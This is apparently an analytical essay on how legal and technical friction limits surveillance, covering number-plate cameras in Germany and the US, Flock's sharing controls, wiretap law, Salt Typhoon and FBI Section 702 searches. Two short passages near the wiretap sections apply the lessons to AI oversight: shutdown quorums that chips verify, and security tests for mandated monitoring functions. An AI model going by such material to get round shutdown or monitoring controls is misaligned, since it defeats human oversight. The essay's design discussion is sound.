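German police delete scanned number plates that produce no match, and for ten years the country's constitutional court thought this was enough to protect drivers' rights. *Kennzeichenfahndung vorerst gestoppt*, by the German civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, quotes the conditions of the court's 2008 ruling. A scan did not interfere with a driver's rights if the police compared the plate immediately and found no match, and if law and technology ensured that the record stayed anonymous and was deleted without trace. The group thought the ruling would encourage politicians to propose other kinds of instant checking.

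Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) that a scan interferes with the right to informational self-determination, broadly a person's right to decide who uses data about them, even if the system deletes the plate at once. This reversed the court's earlier position, in a case brought by a man who drove between his homes in Bavaria and Austria. The police want to check every car, so they intend to include drivers whose plates match nothing. Deletion still made the interference significantly less serious.

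Since every scan was now an interference, the state had to justify every operation. The court allowed scanning only to protect interests of considerable weight, such as life, liberty or valuable property. Police had to document their grounds and could not scan across an unlimited area. They could compare plates only with the parts of the police database relevant to the operation, and could reuse a match for another purpose only to protect a comparably important interest. The court declared parts of Bavaria's law void and gave the legislature until the end of 2019 to repair others.

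The rule about the comparison list prevents a kind of mission creep that deletion does not. Even if a camera stores nothing, officials can use it for new purposes by adding the plates of tax debtors to the list, and later those of protesters. New Hampshire is strict about storage but lenient about the list, since its permitted uses include finding cars with suspended registrations and cars whose owners are suspected of any motor-vehicle violation.

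The day after the ruling was published, LfD Niedersachsen, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, demanded that the state's interior ministry switch off a pilot speed camera system. The system measured drivers' speed over a stretch of road and had nothing to do with wanted cars. Nobody had expanded it, but its legal basis had depended on the idea that an instantly deleted scan didn't count as an interference with drivers' rights.

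### A toll system closed to the police

Germany also keeps some records from a plate-reading system for years but bars the police from using them. The system, a motorway toll for lorries, records each vehicle's plate, route, time and payment, and inspectors can also collect a photograph and the driver's name. The law originally allowed these data to be used only for collecting and enforcing the toll. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) describes what became of that rule in *Zulässigkeit der Verwendung von Daten aus dem Maut-System zur Strafverfolgung* (2005).

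In August 2003 a local court in Gummersbach ordered the seizure of toll data after a container lorry was stolen. It interpreted the limit narrowly, in light of the general rules of criminal procedure. The federal data protection commissioner asked parliament to clarify the law, and in 2004 parliament added a sentence forbidding the transfer, use or seizure of toll data under any other legislation. Because the sentence explicitly covered seizure, courts could no longer order it under a general power.

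Within about a year, prosecutors were barred from consulting toll data in a case where a driver had used his lorry to kill someone. The research service considered the ban lawful. It thought constitutional doubts might arise if toll data were the only possible way to solve a capital crime, but saw too little sign of that here. It still suggested that parliament consider aligning the toll law with general data-protection law, which made an exception for prosecuting crimes.

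Politicians tried to lift the ban more than once. Humanistische Union's *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* responds to an interior minister who had announced a bill to lift it, and the group's *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden* responds to calls for access to the data after the murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl. In June 2017 the justice minister of Baden-Württemberg, Guido Wolf, proposed opening the data to prosecutors. The FDP's *Mautdaten* (2017) reports that Wolfgang Kubicki, deputy leader of the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), called the plan unconstitutional and an incredible breach of promise.

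That promise may explain why this statute lasted when the laws limiting DNA databases did not. According to Humanistische Union, parliament had approved the toll system only on condition that the data served no other purpose, so anyone who wanted to change the rule had to publicly break that promise. Even so, a bill from the Deutscher Bundestag, mainly about charging lorries for their carbon dioxide emissions, proposed allowing the use of pseudonymised toll data. In July 2026 a haulage association was lobbying to open the data for checks on cabotage (foreign hauliers carrying domestic loads), according to the Lobbyregister's *Schließung des Fianzierungskreislaufs Straße* (2026).

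The toll law shows an exception to the advice that a designer should assume a court can obtain whatever a register stores. A legislature can explicitly prohibit courts from obtaining the data, although a later legislature can remove the prohibition. Under such a limit, police must sometimes do without evidence in a serious case, and the designer should expect its supporters to have to defend it just after a murder.

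### Sharing as a setting

In the United States, many of the equivalent decisions were settings in Flock's software. According to The Next Web, the company was founded in 2017 and its customers include about 6,000 law enforcement agencies and about 1,000 private organisations. Each customer owns the data from its cameras, but much of the product's value comes from searching other customers' data. A police department could share its data with chosen agencies one at a time. Switching on "statewide lookup" or "national lookup" could replace hundreds of these separate approvals by letting participating agencies across the state or the country search the data.

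*Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), from a city oversight body in Berkeley, California, lists several cases that came to light in 2025. In July an audit by Berkeley's police found that outside agencies had searched the city's data using the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the two main federal agencies for immigration and border enforcement. In August the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had broken state law by letting CBP search Illinois data through national lookup. Agencies elsewhere had logged searches connected with political demonstrations. The Berkeley log records only what officers typed, so it does not prove that either federal agency received data, but the Illinois finding concerned actual access.

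Flock responded by removing some of the routes. In an email to California police agencies, Flock Safety (2026) said it had switched off national lookup for all of them in March 2025. In June it blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up new sharing arrangements with them and, with its customers' consent, ended existing ones. The Next Web reports that Flock removed federal bodies from its statewide and national lookups in August 2025, and in January 2026 gave each agency a single switch to turn off all federal sharing. These measures don't depend on the searcher's honesty, because a blocked agency gets no results whatever it types.

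### What Mountain View found

Mountain View, a Californian city of about 80,000 people, had seemingly strong limits on sharing number-plate data. State law barred police from sharing it outside California, and the city's own policy required the police chief or a delegate to approve each Californian agency before it got access. About 75 agencies had approval.

The approvals made little difference. Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026) found that more than 250 other agencies ran about 600,000 searches of the city's data between December 2024 and December 2025. Statewide lookup was on from August 2024, when the first camera went live, until the police turned it off in January 2026. National lookup was also on for one camera for about three months in 2024, and federal agencies ran searches that included that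 camera. KTVU's *Mountain View turns off license plate readers because of 'unauthorized' federal use* notes that ICE was not among the agencies named.

A statewide search covers every participating camera, so most of the officers who ran the 600,000 searches were probably not interested in Mountain View. The number mainly measures how much the setting exposed. Nobody outside the police could tell what the searches were for, because the department had blacked out the "reason" field before releasing the records.

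The city and the company disagree about whose fault this was. The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) calls it a system failure by Flock, which it says turned on the nationwide setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. In an email to California agencies, Flock says that sharing settings and individual searches are visible to every agency at all times, but concedes that stronger safeguards would have served its customers better. Both accounts may be largely right. The police audited the system regularly but mostly looked at searches by their own officers. They found the outside searches only in a deeper review, prompted partly by the newspaper's request for records. By then Flock no longer had the 2024 records that would have shown whether the federal searches returned any Mountain View plates.

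Even the approved list included the police in El Cajon, whom California's attorney general was suing for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. El Cajon had run about 7,000 searches that included Mountain View's data, and lost its access only after the newspaper asked about it. Lisa Femia, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls it "side door sharing" when an approved agency runs a search for someone else and passes on the result. No setting can prevent this, but a shorter list of partners makes it less likely.

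The police chief switched off all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026, and three weeks later the council voted unanimously to end the contract. The chief credited the cameras with helping to investigate burglaries and a kidnapping, but the city gave up that help because it could not trust the limits on what was kept and shared.

### Typed reasons and menus

Flock had also tried to restrict searches by purpose. From mid-2025, its software blocked searches if the stated reason contained forbidden terms, such as terms about immigration or reproductive healthcare in states that prohibit sharing data for those purposes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) reports that officers soon found a search would go through if they entered "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason.

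A filter of this kind stops only officers who describe a forbidden search accurately. It also makes the log less informative. Before the filter, an auditor could find immigration searches by looking for the word "immigration", as Berkeley's auditor did. Afterwards, officers may use a vaguer word for the same searches, so a fall in the number labelled "immigration" may mean only that they have learned to avoid that label.

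In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence type from a menu before any search, using categories from the national crime-reporting system. The company argued that this would make audit reports clearer and help prevent prohibited uses. The ACLU replied that a menu merely gives officers a list of acceptable answers. Both points seem correct. A menu stops officers from typing "hehehe" as a reason and lets an auditor count searches by category, but the software cannot check whether a stated reason such as "stolen vehicle" is true. Other systems have required reasons for longer, including the FBI's searches of intelligence data.

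### The August 2026 package

In August 2026, *The Washington Post* reported nearly 50 cases of police officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, many of them to track current or former partners or relatives. Within days, Flock announced changes that make several measures compulsory for police customers by the end of the year but leave the main limits on keeping and sharing data to each customer.

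| Measure | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Assistance | Flags unusual searches for an administrator | Compulsory for police by the end of 2026 |
| Lockout | Suspends a user whose searches meet set criteria until an administrator reviews them | Flock applies it automatically |
| Case code | Ties each search to a police case; officers can bypass it in emergencies, which triggers a review | Compulsory for police by the end of 2026 |
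| Seven-day retention | Replaces the 30-day default | Customer's choice; existing customers keep their current period |
| Evidence Mode | Preserves particular records for an investigation | Free to customers that adopt seven days |
| Offence filter | Limits the offences for which other agencies may search a customer's cameras | Customer's choice |

The Next Web reports that Langley told reporters he had resisted making case codes compulsory, but had come to think that "we got this one wrong". A case code is better than a typed reason because an auditor can open the case file and see whether the plate is relevant. But that check takes time, and an officer who wants to track a former girlfriend can enter the number of a real but unrelated case. The value of case codes depends on how many of them auditors sample and check.

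Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better about (not) giving your* that police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees accused of searching for friends and family and letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. The department discovered the misuse through Flock's audit tool, which was then still voluntary. The ACLU points out that nobody knows how many offenders the tool misses. Without an independent evaluation, it could be catching 95 per cent of offenders or 5 per cent.

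Unlike an audit report, a lockout stops the next search without waiting for anyone to read the log. Lockouts will probably work best against someone who searches for the same plate dozens of times. An officer who looks up a former partner once a week, among many routine searches, may never trigger a lockout. The administrator who lifts the suspension may also be a colleague of the suspended officer.

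The ACLU's objection to Evidence Mode shows how two reasonable measures, short retention and mandatory case codes, can conflict. The ACLU considers the seven-day default a possible step forward, though it recommends 48 hours. Its question is what Evidence Mode preserves. Langley describes detectives choosing specific records for an active investigation, but the ACLU quotes another Flock statement that when a search is tied to a case number, "that data is preserved". Every police search will soon need a case code, except in an emergency. If a code were enough to preserve everything a search covers, weekly searches would leave the camera in the earlier table with 3.65 million records at the end of the year instead of 70,000. Preserving only the records detectives choose would keep a small fraction of that, so customers should get the answer in writing before relying on the seven-day limit.

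### Warrants, staffing and the police view

Critics also object to who makes the decisions. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm that is suing two cities over their cameras, called the package "window dressing". It noted that police departments still choose their own retention periods, and said its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, has shown that audits achieve little where the auditors are understaffed. It wants police to get a warrant from a judge before they search stored plate data. This would give a second person the power to refuse a search, which none of Flock's measures does.

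Schwartz and Alajaji (2026) go further in *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance*, treating the connected camera networks as inherently dangerous, whatever rules govern the searches. On that view, better settings would not solve the problem, and the remedy is to have far fewer records or none. This argument is strongest against storing plates that match nothing, since New Hampshire and Germany both use plate readers without keeping those.

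Police representatives mostly defend keeping the records by pointing to results. Langley says Flock's technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it helped detect over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. The company's figures do not show how many cases police would have solved anyway, or how many depended on records more than a week old. Police can use a hotlist alert to find a stolen car without any stored record of past sightings. Chuck Wexler, who heads a policing think tank, told Rankin and Lauer that a balance between privacy and effectiveness is possible, but is more likely to come from departments' policies than from a supplier's changes. Mountain View had such a policy, so departments would also have to check that the software follows it.

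The package's compulsory audits and case codes apply to law enforcement customers. But Capelouto (2026) notes in *Flock tightens guardrails aimed at stopping cops from abusing its license plate* that businesses and homeowners' associations also buy the cameras, often with less oversight.

### State laws in 2025 and 2026

A state law can make a supplier's default setting mandatory. New Hampshire has long had the strictest rule. The state at first banned plate readers almost entirely (New Hampshire General Court, *Use of Automated Number Plate Scanning Devices Prohibited*, 2009). In 2016 it allowed them under the three-minute rule, but the legislature set the whole section of the law to expire on 1 January 2027.

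That sunset clause would have ended the safeguard along with the permission. In May 2026 the New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the use of number plate scanning devices* (2026) removed the expiry date, so the three-minute rule stays. The docket from the New Hampshire General Court (2026) records unanimous committee votes for the change, 15–0 in the House and 5–0 in the Senate. A sunset clause should apply only to the permission, so that the safeguard remains if legislators let the permission lapse.

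Virginia chose a middle course in 2025 with a law that limits retention to 21 days and restricts the purposes of searches. Under that limit, the example camera would have 210,000 records. The Institute for Justice cites a news report that agencies across the state are failing to comply with the law. California's ban on out-of-state sharing did not prevent the breaches in Mountain View either.

A rule is easier to enforce when an inspector can check compliance without knowing anyone's motives. New Hampshire's attorney general may examine any plate reader or server, and can ask a court to ban an agency from using the devices if it repeatedly breaks the rules. An inspector can look for records older than three minutes and ask the agency to explain any that turn up. To enforce a rule about purposes, an inspector would have to investigate the reason for each search.

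### What limited use and what only recorded it

These measures differ in how well they stop a dishonest user with a valid login. Early deletion works because the old records are gone. Switching off national lookup stops outsiders from searching, unless an insider searches on their behalf. The German toll law relies on courts and officials obeying it, but it leaves them no lawful way to obtain the data for another purpose. Typed reasons, offence menus and case codes don't stop the dishonest user. They leave a record, which may deter people who think someone will read it, though in Mountain View nobody read the relevant part for more than a year.

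Search logs therefore need to be kept longer than records of drivers. A short retention period protects drivers, but applying it to the search log also protects people who misuse the system. Mountain View could not find out what the federal agencies had seen in 2024 because Flock had not kept the records. The city could have found out from a log kept several years longer than the plate data, although such a log contains plate numbers and needs its own limits on access.

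Flock also controlled the limits that did work in its system. According to the Berkeley board, the company's proposed contract with that city let it upgrade the platform without the customer's consent, and the board blames the same clause for lookups being turned on elsewhere without notice. It asked the council to require Flock to get the city's written consent before changing any feature that affects access or sharing. Mountain View required its police chief to approve every agency that wanted its data, but had no effective way to make Flock ask before changing such features.

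## Requiring a second organisation to act: telephone interception

Telephone interception in the United States has a stricter safeguard than Mountain View's number-plate cameras had. The police cannot start a wiretap themselves, because an employee of the phone company has to switch it on. An officer who wants to misuse the system therefore needs help from someone who has a different employer and no stake in the case.

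### How a lawful wiretap works

An investigator applies to a judge for an order. The application names the suspected offence and explains why ordinary methods are not enough. An order lasts up to 30 days, and a judge can extend it. The investigator then gives the order to the carrier (the phone company), where an employee checks that it is valid and covers the number in the request. The employee enters the number into the switch, the equipment that connects calls. The switch then copies the target's calls and details such as the numbers dialled, and sends them to the agency. When the order expires, the carrier ends the tap.

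The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires American carriers to build networks that let them intercept a customer's communications, extract the call details and deliver both to the government. Carriers must do this unobtrusively and protect any communications that the interception order does not cover. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, summarises these duties in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

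The friction comes from section 105 of the law, *Systems security and integrity* in the U.S. Code. An interception within a carrier's switching premises needs both a court order or other lawful authorisation and the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's own officers or employees. The FCC's *Policies and procedures for employee supervision and control* (2021) also requires each carrier to make a senior person responsible for meeting this requirement, and staff need the carrier's authorisation as well as the legal one.

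The employee doesn't reconsider whether the suspicion is justified, since that is the judge's job. The check stops an officer who has no order, has the wrong number or wants to keep listening after the order has expired. It also creates a record outside the agency. The check happens before the police receive any data, unlike an audit of Flock's case codes.

This safeguard depends on the carrier's willingness to refuse. After the attacks of September 2001, several American phone companies helped the National Security Agency collect communications without the court orders that the law normally required. One company, Qwest, declined. In 2008 Congress gave the companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits, which reduced the legal risk of cooperating again. A carrier that depends on the government for contracts and licences is a weaker check than its formal independence suggests.

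### Direct access in Russia

Russia's interception system, known by its Russian initials, SORM, does not require the operator to act on each interception. According to the European Court of Human Rights' 2015 judgment in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, mobile operators must install the interception equipment, but the security services and police control it from their own remote terminal. The equipment must keep its data hidden from the operator's employees. Operators must also store information about their subscribers for three years in databases that the secret services can search remotely.

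Russian law requires a judge's authorisation, but officers don't have to show it to the operator before they listen. The European Court of Human Rights called showing the authorisation "one of the important safeguards" and found a system without this step "particularly prone to abuse". Russian rules also barred the equipment from logging interceptions, so a supervisor looking for taps without an order would have had no log to compare with the orders on file.

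The remaining step, approval by a judge, was weak too. Some courts never asked for the evidence behind a request, and some authorised intercepting every phone call in an area where a crime had taken place. The judgment concerns the system as a whole, so it doesn't show how often officers tapped phones illegally. Without a log or a second organisation, hardly anyone could have counted the illegal taps.

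### When Sprint automated its part

A carrier can also remove much of the friction itself, just to save work. In 2008 Sprint Nextel, then one of the largest American mobile companies, opened a website for law enforcement. Authorised agents typed in a mobile number and received the phone's GPS coordinates, according to a description quoted in Schneier's *Sprint Provides U.S. Law Enforcement with Cell Phone Customer Location Data*.

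The public learned of the website because Christopher Soghoian, a doctoral student, recorded a Sprint manager at a closed industry conference in October 2009. The manager said that the site had just passed eight million requests in about thirteen months and that there was "no way on earth" his team could have handled so many without it, according to the transcript in Slashdot's *Sprint Revealed Customer GPS Data 8 Million Times*. When Soghoian published the recording that December, Sprint called his account a misrepresentation, according to eWeek's *Sprint Telco's Law Enforcement Cooperation Misrepresented*.

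The eight million are individual requests for a phone's position, or "pings", not customers or court orders. Fox Rothschild's *Alleged That Sprint Provided Law Enforcement Customer GPS Data* (2009) points out that a phone whose position refreshes every minute produces 1,440 pings a day. At that rate, eight million pings would be enough to track about 185 phones for 30 days each, or about 2,800 phones if the position refreshed every 15 minutes. The figure also doesn't show how many requests had a court order, how many were made in emergencies such as a missing child, or how many were improper.

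But the total helps to show where a human check is practical. Sprint had about 110 employees and contractors handling law enforcement requests. Approving every ping would have been impractical, at about 73,000 decisions per person in thirteen months. It would have been easy for them to approve each phone once, before tracking began, because even if every phone was tracked for only a day, at one ping a minute, each person would have made only about 50 approvals over the same period. Sprint could have had a person approve each case and then delivered the coordinates automatically, without reducing the number of pings. Anyone judging such a portal should therefore ask who has to act before the first result appears.

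Section 105 may not have covered the portal anyway. It applies to intercepting communications and to "call-identifying information", which CALEA defines in terms of where a call comes from and goes to. A phone's GPS position isn't obviously a communication or call-identifying information. Carriers could therefore build a very revealing service alongside the interception service Congress had protected. Sprint's service was the cheapest tracking method in Bankston and Soltani's comparison.

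### How the legal scope grew

The carrier has to act on each wiretap, but this does not limit the purposes for which the law allows wiretaps. Congress set those purposes in 1968 by permitting federal wiretaps only for listed offences, including espionage, murder, kidnapping, robbery, extortion and drug dealing. It has added to the list many times since. In 1986 it let federal prosecutors seek orders to intercept electronic messages, as opposed to voice calls, when investigating any federal felony. It added terrorism offences and computer fraud in 2001, and antitrust crimes such as price-fixing in 2006. The list grew much as the lists for DNA collection did, although each change needed a new statute.

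The range of companies that must build in the capability for interception grew without a new law. CALEA applied to telephone carriers, and Congress had exempted "information services" from it. But its definition of a carrier includes any service that the FCC finds to be a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone service, if covering it is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this clause to cover broadband providers and internet calling services that connect to the ordinary phone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision the following year.

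There was a reasonable case for the extension, because a law limited to telephone switches would gradually stop working if criminals moved their calls to the internet. The commission also acted in public and took comments, so the change doesn't fit Koops's narrow definition of creep very well. But a broadband line reveals much more about a person's life than a telephone line did in 1994, and a regulator decided to make it tappable. Drafters who want a law to keep up with technology often include a clause that lets a regulator extend it. They could instead let the regulator propose an extension and require the legislature to approve it.

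### Why there are so few wiretaps

Despite the longer list, American courts authorise few wiretaps for a country of over 300 million people. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* records 1,735 orders, 873 from federal judges and 862 from state judges. That is 24 per cent fewer than in 2024 and 58 per cent fewer than the 4,148 in 2015. It is only 28 per cent more than the 1,358 completed intercepts in the *Wiretap Report 2002*.

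Wiretaps also remain concentrated in drug cases. Drugs were the most serious offence in 51 per cent of the 2025 applications, and 83 per cent involved drugs alone or with other crimes. Homicide and assault came to about 6 per cent. Congress has authorised wiretaps for many more offences than the police use them for, so something other than the list of authorised offences is limiting their use.

One candidate is the 1968 law's rule that an application must show that investigators have tried ordinary methods without success, or that such methods would probably fail or be too dangerous. Judges almost never refuse an application for any reason. In 2013 they approved all but one of 3,577 requests, according to International Business Times' *Phone Wiretaps Increase As Cost Of Warrants Drops by 25%* (2014). Perhaps prosecutors drop weak applications before a judge sees them, or judges accept stock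 explanations. We can't tell from the approval rate whether the requirement deters people or goes unenforced. To find out, someone would have to count the applications that investigators considered and abandoned.

Cost is the other possible explanation. An average wiretap cost $92,963 in 2025, based on the 804 orders for which officials reported costs. Much of that pays for staff to monitor the calls. Drug War Facts' *Average Cost of Wiretaps in the US, 2013* gives an average of $41,119 for that year, down 18 per cent, while the number of wiretaps rose by 5 per cent. By 2025 the number had halved and the average cost, not adjusted for inflation, had more than doubled.

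The details of that pattern fit other explanations better than the friction model, although the model does predict the pattern. The Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 in 2025, a larger drop than the national decline, and the agency said it had cleared a backlog the year before. Wiretaps have fallen by 2,413 since 2015, and those in which drugs were the most serious offence account for 2,405 of that fall. A general rise in cost should have reduced wiretaps for other offences too.

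Wiretaps have also become less useful. In 2025 officials encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 486 of them. Some investigators have probably moved to other sources, such as stored messages or location records. The courts' figures would miss much of this shift. The U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) excludes foreign-intelligence interceptions and most uses of pen registers, which record the numbers a phone contacts but not what people say.

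Cost and the necessity rule probably keep wiretaps out of routine cases, because an agency won't spend $93,000 and weeks of staff time investigating a petty theft. But they don't prevent long or expensive wiretaps in cases an agency cares about. One federal wiretap order in a California drug investigation was extended ten times, for 330 days of listening, and a 90-day wiretap in Michigan cost $2.8 million. Most of the expense is also accidental friction, which would shrink if software did the listening.

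### When outsiders take over the capability

Equipment that carries out lawful wiretaps can also carry out unlawful ones. In March 2005 the Greek prime minister learned that someone had been tapping his mobile phone. The targets also included the mayor of Athens, a US embassy employee and at least 100 other prominent people, according to the account quoted in *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2007). All were customers of Vodafone Greece, and the taps had begun the previous year.

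The intruders used the lawful interception capability in Vodafone's own exchanges, according to Spinellis, who co-wrote the main technical study of the case. A supplier's update had installed this capability, although Vodafone had not bought the management system that operators use to set up and record authorised taps. Spinellis also found logging and procedures badly lacking. The checklist for DNA databases covered legal powers that nobody was using yet, and the Athens case suggests that a checklist should also cover unused technical capabilities. Blaze (2007), in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal*, concluded that built-in interception functions become inviting targets, a danger he and other security researchers had warned about since the 1990s.

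The American case was far larger. In autumn 2024 it emerged that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into major phone and internet companies. Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the group breached at least nine American companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. By August 2025 the FBI had concluded that the group had targeted over 80 countries, and about 600 organisations had received warnings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FCC to vote on reversing telecom security rulemakings next month* (2025).

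Officials were slow to confirm that the group had reached the wiretap systems. Nextgov/FCW's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024) relayed a press report that the hackers might have been inside them for months. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, jointly said that the hackers had stolen call records, compromised some people's private communications and copied information covered by court-ordered requests. Two months later the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) said only that the group "may have targeted" the wiretap systems. But Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) reports that investigators concluded that the breach included them.

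That article mainly covers a later intrusion, at the agency's end of the process. In February 2026 the FBI found unusual activity in an unclassified system that holds pen-register data and determined that someone had got in through a third party. The breach exposed the phone numbers of people under surveillance. Press reports linked it to China, though Nextgov/FCW could not confirm the link. According to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026), the system also held personal details of people under investigation. A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to find out which of its agents the FBI had noticed. Involving a second organisation in each wiretap therefore gives intruders a second place to look for the targets' names.

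### Why the carrier's step does not stop an intruder

A police officer needs a judge's approval, a paper order and the help of a carrier's employee to use the switch for interception, but an intruder who has taken control of the carrier's systems can bypass all three. Section 105 requires an employee to act, but the switch cannot verify that a command comes from an employee or that an order is on file, so requiring another form or signature would delay only the police.

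The police pay about $93,000 on average for each wiretap, whereas an intruder pays mostly for the break-in and can then add targets cheaply. For illustration, if a break-in cost $5 million, the cost per target would be $50,000 with 100 targets and $5,000 with 1,000. Doubling the paperwork for a lawful wiretap would not change the intruder's costs.

CALEA requires carriers to conduct wiretaps unobtrusively so that suspects don't notice them, and the same secrecy hides an illegal tap from its victims. Somebody else has to look for illegal taps, for example by regularly comparing active taps with the orders on file. The comparison has to use equipment that an intruder doesn't control, because a compromised switch may give a false list of taps.

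Some measures restrain both the police and intruders. Deleting old target lists leaves less to steal, and removing an unneeded interception function prevents anyone from taking it over. Cryptographic designs can go further by making access depend on keys held in separate places. In an AI oversight tool, a quorum for shutting down chips would likewise protect against outsiders only if the chips themselves, not just the office sending the command, checked the approvals.

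### The response to Salt Typhoon

The FCC first responded in January 2025, five days before the change of administration, by ruling that section 105 itself obliges carriers to protect their networks against all unlawful interception, including by hackers. It said carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic practices such as replacing default passwords and controlling which staff can reach which systems. It also proposed rules requiring a wide range of communications companies to adopt cybersecurity plans.

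Three trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and in November 2025, under a new chairman, it did. It argued that section 105 covers only interceptions within a carrier's switching premises, and that it couldn't enforce its reading of the law without first making rules and taking public comments. It also called the January standard too vague to show carriers which weaknesses to repair. Carriers had meanwhile agreed to install security updates faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information about threats. In a dissenting statement, one commissioner objected that after the next breach there would be no standard for judging a carrier.

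The majority's reading of section 105 is plausible, since the text is about who may activate a tap. But the commission's own account of the attack weakens its case for relying on voluntary measures. According to the commission, the hackers exploited publicly known vulnerabilities and other avoidable weaknesses, which a basic mandatory standard would address.

Later proposals have avoided general requirements. In April 2026 the FCC proposed new restrictions aimed at companies controlled by foreign adversaries, and some of these companies may still operate in the United States (Carr, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). The restrictions would not fix the weaknesses in American carriers' own networks. In September Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill to create voluntary security practices for the industry and a voluntary independent certification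 (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*; DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

The government also had an earlier warning. According to Gallagher, a report CISA commissioned in 2022 found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks, and the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not enter the networks through one of the main weaknesses the report identified.

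American carriers must build in a wiretap capability, but they decide much of the security around it themselves. Congress would have found it easier to require security too in 1994, when the police badly wanted the capability and the carriers were already negotiating over its terms. Legislators who order data centres to install a monitoring or shutdown function will have the same opportunity, and they can make the function's use conditional on an independent security test.

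## Requiring reasons and approval for each search

A wiretap in the United States requires a judge's order and a phone company employee to switch it on. An FBI agent who searches communications that the government already holds needs neither, so any friction has to come at the moment of the search. Since 2019, the FBI has added friction in stages to searches of the data it receives under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The government publishes yearly counts of these searches, which makes it possible to test the effects of written reasons, defaults and prior approval.

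### Foreign targets and American names

Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies require American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners the agencies believe are abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves certifications once a year. Each certification covers a category of intelligence, such as counterterrorism, and comes with rules for choosing targets and searching the data. No judge approves the individual targets, of whom there were about 350,000 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

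The agencies may not target "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and American companies and associations. But when an American writes to a foreign target, the agencies collect the message too, and an agent can find it by searching for the American's name, phone number or email address.

These searches raise a question of mission creep because data collected to learn about foreigners can be used to learn about Americans, whom the government could otherwise monitor only with a court order. Until 2024, the FBI was the only one of the four agencies with access to the raw data that could search it purely for evidence of a crime. The surveillance court had approved that use, so it doesn't fit Koops's narrow definition of creep very well. Individual searches that broke the rules are clearer cases. Under those rules, a search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, be based on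 specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and avoid retrieving more than necessary.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) lists searches from 2020 and 2021 that lacked facts to justify them. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Requiring new legislation for each new purpose would not have stopped these searches, because nobody had proposed a new purpose for the data.

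Defenders of the programme point out that a search collects nothing new and that the FBI receives data on only about 3 per cent of the targets. The *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, repeats the board's unanimous 2014 conclusion that the programme would be a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent" because it cannot monitor any American comprehensively. This restriction limits how much a search for 19,000 donors could reveal, but it doesn't give the FBI a proper reason to run one.

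### The frictions in order

In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's search rules, as staff applied them, violated Section 702 and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. Unlike the other three agencies, the FBI did not make staff write down why they were searching for information about an American. From 2019 the FBI's software hid the contents of the results until the user gave a reason.

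Users could pick a reason for each search from a menu of common ones, but in 2021 the court doubted that a menu choice counted as a statement of facts. The FBI replaced the menu with a blank text box that autumn. Some users still found ways to read the results without filling in the box. Since September 2023, they have had to fill it in before the search runs.

Until summer 2021, the FBI's search tools covered several databases at once and included Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. The FBI had chosen that default so that agents would not miss a threat, but many agents searched the data without realizing it. Users now have to opt in, and the FBI also added a reminder for those who leave the data out.

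In June 2021 the FBI also began requiring an attorney's approval for large batch searches. A batch search runs many search terms under a single justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of improper searches. The rule first applied to batches of 100 or more, and since September 2023 it has applied to all batches.

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 went furthest. It requires a supervisor or attorney to approve every search for an American in advance, except in emergencies that could cause death or serious injury. The FBI allows only attorneys to give this approval. The Justice Department must audit each of these searches within 180 days. The Act also wrote most of the earlier changes into law.

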